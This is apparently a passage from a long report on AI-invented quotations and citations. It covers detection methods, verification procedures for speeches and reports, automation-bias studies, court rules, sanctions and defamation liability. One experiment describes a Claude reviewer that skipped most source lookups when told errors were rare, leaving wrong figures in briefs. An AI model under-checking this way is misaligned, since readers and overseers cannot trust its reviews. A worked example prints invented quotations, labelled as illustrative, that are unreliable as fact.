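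A falsehood that the model repeats every time also scores 0, because the score measures how stable an answer is. A model that has learned a popular misquotation of Einstein will give it very consistently. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) points out that Farquhar and colleagues distinguished such confident errors from the arbitrary ones their method targets.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well detectors catch self-consistent errors. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all agreed with the model's top answer. They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Semantic entropy scored 0.82–0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but 0.36–0.54 on self-consistent ones. Larger models made far fewer of the varying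 errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. If that trend has continued, consistency checks are becoming less useful as models improve.

Semantic entropy may also miss false claims that build on earlier ones in a long draft. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examined runs of false claims in long answers from four small Qwen models. Semantic entropy was about 30% lower on the later claims in a run than on the first, although there were almost four times as many later claims. Once a model has written a false premise, it can apparently continue from it with little uncertainty. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) improves the grouping step by letting an answer belong partly to several groups, but its method covers only short answers.

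### Reading the activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations while it writes. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations token by token. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web to label such details in thousands of long answers as supported or not. The simplest probe then learned a weight for each number in the activations:

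p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations for one token, w holds the weights, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. The score for a name or date is the highest probability among its tokens. Scoring adds almost no computation to generating the text.

Obeso and colleagues set each detector to wrongly flag 10% of genuine details. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe caught 65% of invented details, a version that also slightly modified the model caught 72%, and semantic entropy caught 39%. The labels were imperfect. In a test with planted errors, the labelling system found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. The researchers conclude that the probes aren't ready for production use, partly because a meaningful reduction in hallucinations meant losing about half of the correct answers.

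A probe of this kind is also poorly suited to catching misattribution. If a draft credits one real critic with another's sentence, there is no invented name to flag. Users of a commercial chatbot can't normally read its activations, but they could run the finished draft through an open model with a probe attached. Probes did nearly as well on text written by other models as on text written by the model they were attached to.

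Later work is less favourable to probes. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested seven models with up to 7 billion parameters and found that simple measures of output confidence detected errors better than probes in all but the smallest model. Pushing the activations in the direction the probe had identified corrected none of the errors. The two studies used different models and tests, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the advantage of probes depends on the setting. *Features as Rewards* (2026) suggests a more modest role, in which a probe that needs little compute screens everything and a more compute-intensive checker takes over when the probe's result is uncertain. Alansari and Luqman also favour combining methods, because no method in their survey worked well in all circumstances.

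### Can instructions do the same job?

Many people add a sentence such as "Say if you do not know" to the prompt. This has some effect, since the models in the Nature study declined to answer more often when told that wrong answers would lose them points. But it is far from reliable. GPT-5 in the Artificial Analysis test and GPT-4.1 in Niimi's both gave many false answers even though their instructions allowed them to decline.

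The instruction "Use only these sources" works much better when the prompt includes the sources. In the medical test, with instructions alone, 11 of the 14 models attached a matching quotation to more than 90% of their claims. Telling the models that the quotations must support every point of a claim improved the support for most of them, but some claims still lacked full support. Without supplied documents, the instruction may change only the wording, as seems to have happened when Gemini attributed information to broadcasters without linking to it.

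Asking the model to review its own draft is the least dependable of the three. In one version, which *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* calls chain-of-verification, the model checks its own facts before giving a final answer. Without documents or a search tool, though, it relies on the same parameters that produced the mistake. Tan and colleagues tested a basic form of self-review by asking models whether their answers were true. The method scored 0.67–0.85 on varying errors and 0.53–0.75 on self-consistent ones, on the scale where 0.5 is guessing.

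A different model makes a better reviewer than the one that wrote the text. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error every time. Adding a probe on a second model also improved detection of these errors in every model Tan and colleagues tested.

In the opening example, a second checker with the same error rates and fully independent mistakes would cut the chance of a false quotation passing from 19% to about 2%. It would also roughly double the number of false alarms, from 1.9 to 3.7. Real checkers won't be fully independent because models learn from much of the same text, so both may accept a misquotation that is common on the web.

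### Why detectors of AI-written text don't help

Detectors of AI-written text, such as GPTZero or the one that Suvanto and colleagues built, don't show whether a quotation is real, because they analyze only the text and don't check what anyone said. "Men's power is not an abstraction" would get the same score if Elina Pahnke had written it. The quotations in an AI-written speech can all be genuine, and a speechwriter can paste an invented one into a speech otherwise written by hand.

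A clean result from such a detector also doesn't rule out ordinary human error. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) cites a review of the medical literature from 2015, years before ChatGPT, which estimated that about 25% of citations misrepresented their source in some way and about 12% did so seriously.

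## How should people check a draft before it is delivered or published?

To catch an invented quotation, somebody has to open its source. Software can search a transcript for the words, but a person has to decide whether the source is good enough, whether the draft uses it fairly and what to do when the search finds nothing. Newsrooms, auditors and speechwriting offices developed methods for this long before chatbots existed, and those methods need only small changes.

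### A procedure for speeches and reports

The strictest offices have one person supply the evidence and another judge it. At the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, the team that writes a report must link every sentence to its evidence. An analyst who didn't work on the report then opens each link and passes or fails the sentence, as GAO's *The Rigorous Process for Producing Fact-Based Information* (2019) explains. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, has a similar system. OCCRP's *Fact-Checking* tells authors to footnote every sentence and not to change a word once the check begins. A senior editor who didn't edit the story settles any remaining doubts.

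Speechwriters have less time but use some of the same methods. Mary Kate Cary, who wrote speeches for President George H. W. Bush, recalls on the Miller Center's website that each speech had its own researcher, who put a check mark over every word. Donald Trump's chief speechwriter, Ross Worthington, told a congressional committee in 2022 that he sent contentious points to two checkers, one in the communications department and one on his own staff, according to the Washington Examiner's *Ross Worthington* (2026).

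A procedure for AI-assisted drafts can combine these practices:

1. Stop editing and save a copy. Mark every quotation, name, number, date and reference, including those in headings, captions and tables.
2. Have the drafter write a source beside each one, with the page, paragraph or minute. A chatbot's answer doesn't count as a source.
3. Have a second person open the primary source, which is the recording, transcript, publication or record where the words or facts first appeared.
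4. Compare the wording, confirm who is speaking, and read at least the paragraphs before and after.
5. Record who checked the item, when, and exactly where they found it. Save a copy of any web page.
6. Remove whatever nobody can trace within a set time, along with any sentence that depends on it.
7. Lock the approved quotations. If anyone later changes one, or the sentence that introduces it, repeat steps 3 to 5.
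8. After the last change, compare every quotation in the final text with the record.

For step 3, OCCRP doesn't accept another outlet's report as proof. If The New York Times reports that a company was founded in 2018, the author must find the company's own records or attribute the date to the Times. When a reporter has only notes of an interview, OCCRP usually doesn't allow word-for-word quotations from it.

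One fact-checker described by The Atlantic (2024) considers the most important question to be what the author is most worried about. If the draft is AI-assisted, the checker should also ask which passages came from a chatbot and whether the chatbot had the text of the sources to work from.

Speeches and reports differ mostly in the last two steps. A speech may change until the speaker walks on stage, so the version to check is the one on the teleprompter, though no procedure covers what the speaker improvises. Pro Rhetoric's *On speechwriting, and fact-checking, in the White House* quotes Sarah Hurwitz, who wrote speeches for Michelle Obama, recalling pages-long emails from fact-checkers at 11 p.m. the night before a big speech. A speechwriter who replaces a quotation at that hour needs someone available to check the new one.

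Checkers usually have more time with a report than with a speech, but the same quotation may also appear in the summary, the press release and the slides. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Fact-checking 101* advises checking all versions to make sure that corrections carried over.

### A draft with five faults

The speechwriter working on arts funding has asked a chatbot for an opening. Every person and publication in the result is invented for this example, including the regional theatre critic, who is now named Moira Tennant.

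> Friends, our theatres are in trouble, and the people who know them best have said so. The critic Moira Tennant told Parliament's culture committee in March, "Subsidised theatre has lost its nerve." The committee's chair, Alan Reddy, said more bluntly, "We pay for roofs and let the actors go." Sofia Lind, who runs the Kestrel Theatre, admitted last year, "We stopped taking risks the day we started filling in forms." A 2023 study in the Journal of Regional Theatre found that two new plays in three now close within a fortnight. The Audit Office's 2024 report on arts grants shows that cuts have driven away one theatregoer in five. This government did that damage, and we will put it right. We will restore the grants, guarantee them for five years, and ask our theatres to surprise us again.

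The drafter attached no sources, so the checker has to look for them. The times are rough guesses.

| Item | What the checker finds | Fault | Decision | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennant | The committee's transcript has "Some of our subsidised theatres have lost a little of their nerve" | Altered quotation | Restore her words | 3 |
| Reddy | The words are in the transcript, but Ines Kowal of the actors' union said them in reply to his question | Misattribution | Credit Kowal | 3 |
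| Lind | Nothing in the theatre's publications or two newspaper archives, and no reply from her office | Probably a fabricated quotation | Cut | 15 |
| 2023 study | No library catalogue or index lists the journal | Fabricated reference | Cut | 8 |
| Audit Office | The report exists and says audiences fell by a fifth, mainly because theatres closed during the pandemic | Unsupported citation | Cut | 10 |

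Checking the five items takes 39 minutes, 23 of them spent on the two that can't be found. The checker never learns whether Lind said the sentence, so they should mark it "not traced" and list the places they searched. A time limit keeps the search from taking all afternoon.

The checker must also cut "Even those in charge admit it", which introduced Lind; "The damage can be measured", which introduced the figures; and "This government did that", which relied on the misread audit report. The checker must confirm the month of the hearing, the job titles and the spelling of the names, and somebody has to ask whether the party has agreed to five years of guaranteed grants.

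The corrected speech has two quotations, no figures and a much milder line from Tennant. If the speaker wants something stronger, the speechwriter can read the rest of the transcript and see whether a witness said it.

### How many errors do people catch?

People miss many errors even when the source is on the screen. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and participants had to say whether the figure was right. They caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that required them to apply the rules for what counted as an emission.

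Checking a speech probably follows the same pattern, though nobody has tested it. A changed word is fairly easy to spot with the transcript open, but it is harder to notice that a real report doesn't support the claim it is cited for. If two people check independently and each catches 82% of errors, together they catch about 97%. If each catches 31% of the errors that depend on interpretation, together they catch only about 52% of them.

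A bonus for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference. Asking people to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one made them reject slightly fewer figures, but they rejected fewer correct ones as well as fewer wrong ones, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer. It may still be sensible for the checker to flag problems and the drafter to fix them, as OCCRP does. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, so they may make better reviewers.

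Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and experts have it too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, by contrast, whether the first three suggestions were right made no difference. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so no single figure applies to speechwriters.

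#### Deadlines and polished prose

The evidence on time pressure is limited. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 assessments with AI advice. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 assessments (about 7%), and correct advice led them to fix a mistake in 29. Time pressure didn't make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The researchers had too little data for a firm statistical test.

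Fluent writing may also lower people's guard. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

#### Citations that nobody opens

There is better evidence that citations make readers more trusting. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), an experiment with 4,927 American adults, found that reference links raised trust in AI answers, and did so just as much when the links were broken or invented. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot. Citations raised their trust even when the researchers had picked them at random, though relevant ones raised it more. Participants checked a citation in just under 10% of the answers that had any (193 of 1,976). Those who checked trusted the answer less, but they may have checked because they already had doubts.

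People don't check references much more even when their task is to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. For every chatbot, the students moved the mouse over fewer than a quarter of the references and clicked on even fewer, with the highest click rate about 12%, for ChatGPT. The study is very small, but its findings agree with those of the larger study. A reviewer who sees a neat footnote in an AI draft may assume that someone has already checked the source.

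#### Do warnings help?

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of the research, found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures studied. For example, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its advice on diagnoses. In a study that covered three kinds of task, telling people where a particular system tends to fail worked better. A note at the top of a draft should therefore name a specific fault, such as "this tool shortens quotations".

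Opening the source helps, but not every time. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants answered correctly despite a wrong answer from ChatGPT in 11 cases, and in 7 of those they had checked sources. But in 4 of the 30 cases in which they checked sources, they still ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answer. These numbers are small, and the participants chose when to check. None of the studies here compares requiring people to open every source with letting them decide, so that part of the procedure relies more on newsroom experience than on experiments.

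### Why is it no use asking the chatbot to confirm a quotation?

When a chatbot confirms a quotation without searching, its answer comes from the same parameters that produced the quotation. If it searches and finds the source page, the reviewer still has to read that page.

The confirmation can also make people less likely to notice errors. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to judge details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the full article, a second saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation by another AI. The last two columns show averages for each group, except for the share of errors caught, which is approximate and calculated from the published figures.

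| What people could consult | Seconds per detail | Details accepted as correct | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs from the article | 33 | 64.7% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 86.5% | 40% |

People with the AI explanation were the fastest, felt just as confident as the others and missed well over half of the errors. They scored 1.18 standard deviations lower on the wrong details than the group with the full article, a large effect. Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups, because people who accepted nearly everything were also right about nearly all the correct details.

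The experiment put the AI at some disadvantage. The researchers used a fairly small model and told it to justify each answer, while telling participants that it would check whether the answer was correct. But a user who asks "This is accurate, isn't it?" gives a chatbot much the same instruction to justify the answer.

It is safer for the chatbot to find the passage and the reviewer to make the judgment. The three paragraphs worked well for simple details such as a place name. For summaries and lists, people seemed to do better with the full article, though the difference could have been due to chance.

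AI reviewers need the same discipline. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had a Claude model review short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. The model could look up each figure in the company's filing. When told the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When told that only 3% of the drafts were wrong, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and a wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the 40. Telling it to treat the drafter's record as unverified made little difference. Whenever the model looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the figure.

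Editing for style has the same weakness, because the editor judges a quotation by how it reads. An invented quotation usually reads well, so rereading it gives the editor no new reason to doubt it, as Rosenbaum found after five editorial rounds.

### When is a full check worth the time?

Checking time depends mostly on whether the drafter kept the sources. OCCRP estimates that a fact-checker needs 30 seconds for a footnote that gives the exact location in the source. With an unexplained link to an hour-long interview, the same check could take an hour. Participants in Beck and Irons's experiments took about 50 seconds per item with the source in front of them. At a minute per quotation, checking a speech with 40 quotations takes 40 minutes. If the checker has to find every source, as in the worked example, it takes more than five hours.

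Whether to check an item depends on the stakes as well. If a check always finds the error, it saves time on average when

q × (c − r) > v

A check saves time if q(c − r) > v, where q is the chance that the item is wrong, c is the time needed to deal with the error after publication, r is the time needed to fix it beforehand, and v is the time the check takes. This simplifies a model by Lijo, who uses the example of an error that takes ten hours to deal with after publication and ten minutes to fix beforehand. In that case, a one-minute check is worthwhile if more than 1 item in 590 is wrong, and an eight-minute check if more than 1 in 74 is. For a page number in an online report that can be corrected in half an hour, the eight-minute check saves time only if more than 40% of such items are wrong.

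The formula leaves out the harm to a person who is misquoted and to readers who believe the quotation. That harm is a good reason to check every direct quotation, every claim about a living person and every figure that supports the main argument, regardless of the formula's result.

Few speechwriting offices will ever have a long enough record of correct chatbot output to justify no longer checking it. After n correct items in a row, an office can be 95% confident that the error rate is below roughly 3/n. To show with that confidence that fewer than 1 quotation in 590 is false, it would need about 1,770 correct ones in a row, all from the same tool and the same kind of request. It would have to start counting again with each new version of the model.

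Checking a random sample is defensible when there are many minor details to verify. Suppose a report has 400 references and its authors have already checked the most important ones. If a reviewer checks 60 at random and finds no faults, the full list could still contain about 18. That may be tolerable if the faults are wrong volume numbers. But if the sample contains even one invented work, the reviewer should check all 400, because it shows that somebody added references without opening them.

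An office can also use sampling to find out whether it follows its own procedure. According to GAO (2025), its auditors document the evidence for every fact, and outside reviewers then examine the quality of the work on randomly chosen reports. Many newsrooms do much less. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) says it is now far more common for reporters to be solely responsible for checking their own stories. A speechwriter who works alone can at least wait a day before checking the draft, and work from the sources instead of from the draft.

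### Does checking cancel the time saved?

Some evidence suggests that reviewing AI drafts cancels most of the time they save. When OpenAI introduced GDPval, a test based on real professional work, it said that leading models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. But experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished one. Once they had reviewed GPT-5's work and redone whatever failed, they were only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster than without it. Lijo points out that this assumes every failed draft has to be completely redone. If failures took no time to repair, experts would be about 3.6 times faster. Newer models should fail less often, but as long as each review takes 109 minutes, even a perfect, instant model would make experts only about 3.7 times faster.

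In other studies that Lijo compares, people given AI for writing tasks finished in 40% less time and received better grades. Consultants were 25% faster, and did better work, on tasks that suited the model. Neither result shows that anyone traced the quotations. Researchers also gave consultants a task chosen because the model handled it badly. Those with AI and some training in prompting took 26 minutes, compared with 38 for those without AI, but only 60% reached the right answer, compared with 84.5%. By Lijo's calculation, AI saved time on this task only if someone could correct a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes.

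Software developers have had mixed results with AI. In an early 2025 study by the research group METR, experienced developers took 19% longer when they used it. In a follow-up late that year, returning developers took about 18% less time with it, although METR warned that the people and tasks may not have been typical.

How much time a chatbot saves on a speech, once checking is included, depends on how the speechwriter used it. Suppose a speech with 40 quotations takes her six hours to write by hand, or one hour with a chatbot. If the chatbot worked from transcripts and put a location beside each quotation, checking adds 40 minutes, and most of the saving remains. If it wrote from memory and every source takes as long to find as in the worked example, the total is about 6 hours 12 minutes. The handwritten speech needs checking too, but that should take only about 40 minutes, because she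 found the quotations by reading the sources.

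## What rules do institutions apply, and do they work?

Few institutions check AI-assisted texts themselves. Most require someone to disclose the use of AI, to promise that the sources are real, or to take the blame if they aren't. Courts have the longest record of such rules, partly because lawyers already sign what they file and their opponents have a reason to look up every citation.

### What courts require

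Since December 2023, Canada's Federal Court has required a declaration in the first paragraph of any document that contains AI-generated content. In October 2025 the court's chief justice, Paul Crampton, said that more than half the people at legal conferences raise their hands when asked whether they use AI, yet very few lawyers had declared it. Schmitz (2025), in *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*, also reports that the court's first personal penalty for failing to disclose was $100. Crampton said the declaration lets the other side look harder at the citations. That added scrutiny also gives lawyers a reason not to disclose.

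In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Florida (2026) began requiring whoever signs a filing to certify that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". It also overrode local courts' rules on disclosing AI use, as Jones Day's *Supreme Court of Florida Creates Statewide Standard for Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2026) explains. The new rule is better than a disclosure rule for catching inventions because it concerns the source rather than the tool, so it also covers citations that a person garbled. But a signature doesn't prove that anyone checked the citations, and the rule's wording covers only legal authorities. It wouldn't cover invented evidence, such as the police testimony that ChatGPT made up in a New Mexico murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

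In England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on court procedure, has proposed a third approach. A document would name the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it, and that lawyer wouldn't normally have to mention AI. For trial witness statements, however, lawyers would have to declare that they had not used AI, according to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*. The council's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), exempts spell checking and transcription.

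Outright bans are rare. *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) found that 167 of the 249 had no AI policy, 19 required disclosure and 6 banned some uses. The Canada Industrial Relations Board, for example, bars AI-generated witness statements. None of the six prohibits using AI for legal research.

The table applies each kind of rule to Ebba Busch's speech, as if a court's rules had covered it.

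| Rule | Likely effect on the quotation attributed to Elina Pahnke |
|---|---|
| Disclosure, as in Canada's Federal Court | The party reveals that it used AI, and the quotation can stay |
| Certification, as in Florida but extended to quotations | Somebody has to vouch for a 2017 article they can't find, or cut the line |
| A named person, as proposed in England and Wales | Little change, because everybody already held Busch responsible |
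| A ban on AI-generated evidence, as at the Canada Industrial Relations Board | Staff can't use the quotation, if they obey the ban |

### Rules outside the courts

Newsrooms have had suitable rules for years. In August 2023, the Associated Press told its staff to treat anything from a generative AI tool as "unvetted source material", which would rule out copying a quotation from a chatbot's summary. Ars Technica had a written policy, but it didn't keep invented quotations out. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that the reporter lost his job. Mediahuis suspended Peter Vandermeersch, and both penalties came only after publication.

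Axios also cites a March 2026 paper in which service workers failed to check AI output mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. This suggests that an office benefits more from occasionally inspecting the evidence behind a draft than from circulating a policy.

Governments that buy reports can write the rule into the contract. A British procurement notice from 2024 suggests asking bidders whether they used AI to write their tenders and, if so, whether they checked the result for accuracy. Those questions cover only the bid, but the faults in Deloitte's report for the Australian government were in the finished work. Deloitte repaid the government the last instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000. None of that money went to the academic named in one of the report's false references.

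For its 2026 meeting, ICLR, the AI conference that ran an automatic checker on its submissions, required authors to disclose their use of language models and held them responsible for any false content. If authors break these rules, ICLR can reject their paper without review. The preprint archive arXiv has introduced its first sanctions for AI-related errors, according to The Decoder.

These measures are too recent to have affected the best available figures. Those figures come from an audit, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 cited at least one work that doesn't exist. Fortune (2026) reports that the rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, about ten times the 2023 level.

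Parliaments have paid more attention to confidentiality than to accuracy. In June 2023 the US House of Representatives allowed its offices to use only the paid version of ChatGPT, only for research and evaluation, and never with sensitive data. A staff member could follow these rules and still paste an invented quotation into a speech. Voluntary disclosure hasn't worked either, since none of the British and Swedish parliamentary texts that Suvanto and colleagues searched mentioned using AI. When someone discovers an error, institutions usually correct just that one text. Busch apologised for her speech, and South Africa's government withdrew its draft policy.

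### A database of more than 2,000 court decisions

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started a public database of court cases in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem for the legal profession. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. An opponent's accusation isn't normally enough, though he makes some exceptions. He records different kinds of error separately. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. The lawyers first stood by the fabricated cases, then submitted copies that ChatGPT had also written. The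 judge fined them and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the judges named in the invented opinions.

Because the database counts decisions rather than filings, it misses false citations that nobody noticed, that an opponent quietly got withdrawn, or that the judge ignored. Its coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to find. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) counted 1,058 American cases in the database at the start of June 2026. People representing themselves were responsible for about 60% and lawyers for about 40%.

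Other collections use different rules for which cases to count. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 British entries in October 2026, including suspected and disputed cases. People without lawyers account for 64% of the entries. Neither this figure nor the American one shows that people without lawyers make more errors per filing than lawyers do, because nobody knows how many filings each group prepares with AI.

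Courts can also spread an invention by describing it. The judge in *Mata* attached one of the false opinions to his ruling as an exhibit, marked not to be cited. The legal databases Westlaw and Lexis both imported its full text, including links to other false cases, but replaced it within days with an image and a warning. By June 2026, Lexis showed that other courts had cited *Mata* 289 times, but only one had cited the false case, to describe the danger. Labelling the invention clearly seems to have kept it from spreading.

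### When the correction is wrong too

Two American cases from 2026 show that even people who have been penalized can fail to check their next filing.

In a federal case in Nevada, a local lawyer used AI to help write a motion for a plaintiff whom the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) also represented. The opponents pointed out that it contained false quotations and nonexistent sources. The reply brief then misquoted more sources. About a month later, the plaintiff's lawyers filed an amended motion to fix the errors, but it still cited a nonexistent case and another that doesn't address the point. Six NCOSE lawyers were on the case, and one of them admitted at the hearing that they hadn't read the brief that listed the errors. The judge struck the filings and ordered both NCOSE and the local lawyer's firm to pay the opponents' legal fees, as Masnick (2026) reports in a post openly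 hostile to NCOSE.

The second case, in Delaware, more closely resembles those of Busch and Vandermeersch, who both called their false quotations paraphrases. The day after opponents identified invented quotations in a brief, the lawyer who had signed it filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. In the order of 1 July, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), the judge held that lawyers can't delegate the duty of checking to a paralegal, let alone to a program. Removing the marks turns a fabricated quotation into an unsupported citation, which a search for quoted words can't detect.

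The signer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, according to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026). His firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. In November, Brinsa adds, the court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself and spared the firm. That outcome rewards firms for having a policy, although the policy didn't prevent the error in this case.

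Courts tend to treat what people do after they are caught more harshly than the original error. Brinsa also describes a federal prosecutor who did not mention AI when he told a court that his invented quotations came from a draft filed by mistake. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour.

### Have sanctions reduced the problem?

Sanctions vary widely. In August 2026, a federal judge sitting in Delaware only warned a lawyer (Choe-Groves, 2026). The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi fined another lawyer $2,500 (Bloomberg Law, *Lawyer to Pay $2,500 in Sanctions Over AI-Written Brief*, 2026). An Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500. The largest sums are mostly compensation for the opponents' time, not fines (Bloomberg Law, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*). Courts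 can also end a case, bar a lawyer from it or refer the lawyer for professional discipline.

Whether a penalty deters depends on the chance of being caught as well as the amount. Nobody knows that chance, but if it were 5%, a $2,500 fine would cost a careless lawyer an average of $125 per false filing, and a $59,500 award would cost $2,975. A lawyer also risks embarrassment and lost clients, but somebody representing themselves in a single dispute does not.

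The count grew until early 2026. In February the same appeals court, the Fifth Circuit (2026), wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating" despite years of news stories, training courses and warnings from judges. The count has fallen since then. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By 23 November he had logged 117 for the fourth quarter, a pace that would bring the quarter's total to about 200.

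Meanwhile, AI use has risen. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law students in summer jobs at firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use grew by the same fifth among everyone who files court documents, the 19% fall in cases would mean about a third fewer cases per user. Opponents and judges have also become better at spotting invented citations, which should have raised the number of cases found.

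The drop may still be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin finds some decisions late. His database grew by 879 cases between 17 May and 23 November. If the second quarter's cases were spread evenly, about 700 of those date from after 17 May, so roughly 175 older ones were added late. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too. Judges may also have stopped writing about an error that has become routine. And if models now invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, as in the Delaware brief, fewer errors will be obvious enough to appear in a court decision.

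Even if the decline is real, sanctions are probably not the main cause. Courts have been punishing lawyers publicly since June 2023, yet by subtraction the database has fewer than 950 cases from before 2026, followed by 462 from a single quarter. Sanctions may have taken almost three years to deter lawyers, but Charlotin largely credits better AI tools. He also thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. Lee disagrees, saying he had expected better technology to solve the problem by now and was proved wrong.

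### Who is liable when a real person is misquoted?

A misquoted person would most obviously sue whoever spoke or published the words. In common-law countries, speakers generally can't defend a defamatory statement by saying they were repeating somebody else's, so blaming a chatbot won't protect them. But a false quotation is defamatory only if it damages the person's reputation. A theatre critic credited in a speech with a harmless sentence she never wrote may have no legal case, even if her complaint is justified.

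The leading American decision on misquotation, *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), long predates chatbots. The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson sued over a New Yorker profile that quoted him as calling himself an "intellectual gigolo", among other things he denied saying. The Supreme Court held that deliberately changing a speaker's words doesn't prove a knowing falsehood unless the change materially alters the meaning. The Court also recognised that a quotation can do special damage because it makes people appear to condemn themselves. Masson eventually lost before a jury.

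American public figures must also show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A politician who honestly trusted a chatbot might therefore avoid liability, although this excuse weakens as more people learn that chatbots invent quotations. Private individuals usually have to prove only carelessness. In Britain nobody can sue an MP over words spoken in Parliament, so a person misquoted there depends on the MP to correct the record.

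Suing the developer is harder. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The judge found that the journalist couldn't reasonably have taken the claim as fact, because he had seen warnings about errors and soon established that it was false. The judge also found that the host hadn't shown fault on OpenAI's part and had suffered no damage. The journalist never published the claim, so the ruling gives little guidance on cases where thousands of people hear and believe a false quotation.

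Other suits may test that. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over false statements by its chatbot, but they settled in August 2025, so no court ruled on his claim. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google because an AI Overview said the state's attorney general was suing the company. The company says it lost customers as a result, which would be the kind of damage missing in *Walters*. Its case was still pending in late 2025. In Britain, a taskforce of lawyers has published a draft statement on how existing law applies to harm caused by AI (Pratt 2026, *Lawyers using AI*).

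### Should users or developers carry the responsibility?

Courts hold users responsible for checking citations. The federal appeals court for Ohio and neighbouring states, quoted by AEI, held in April 2026 that lawyers must verify their citations "no matter the tools attorneys use". The best argument for this is that only the user knows how the text will be used. A developer can't tell whether a quotation will end up in a private joke or a deputy prime minister's speech, but the person drafting the speech can check the source or leave the quotation out. Users would also have less reason to check if developers were liable for every error.

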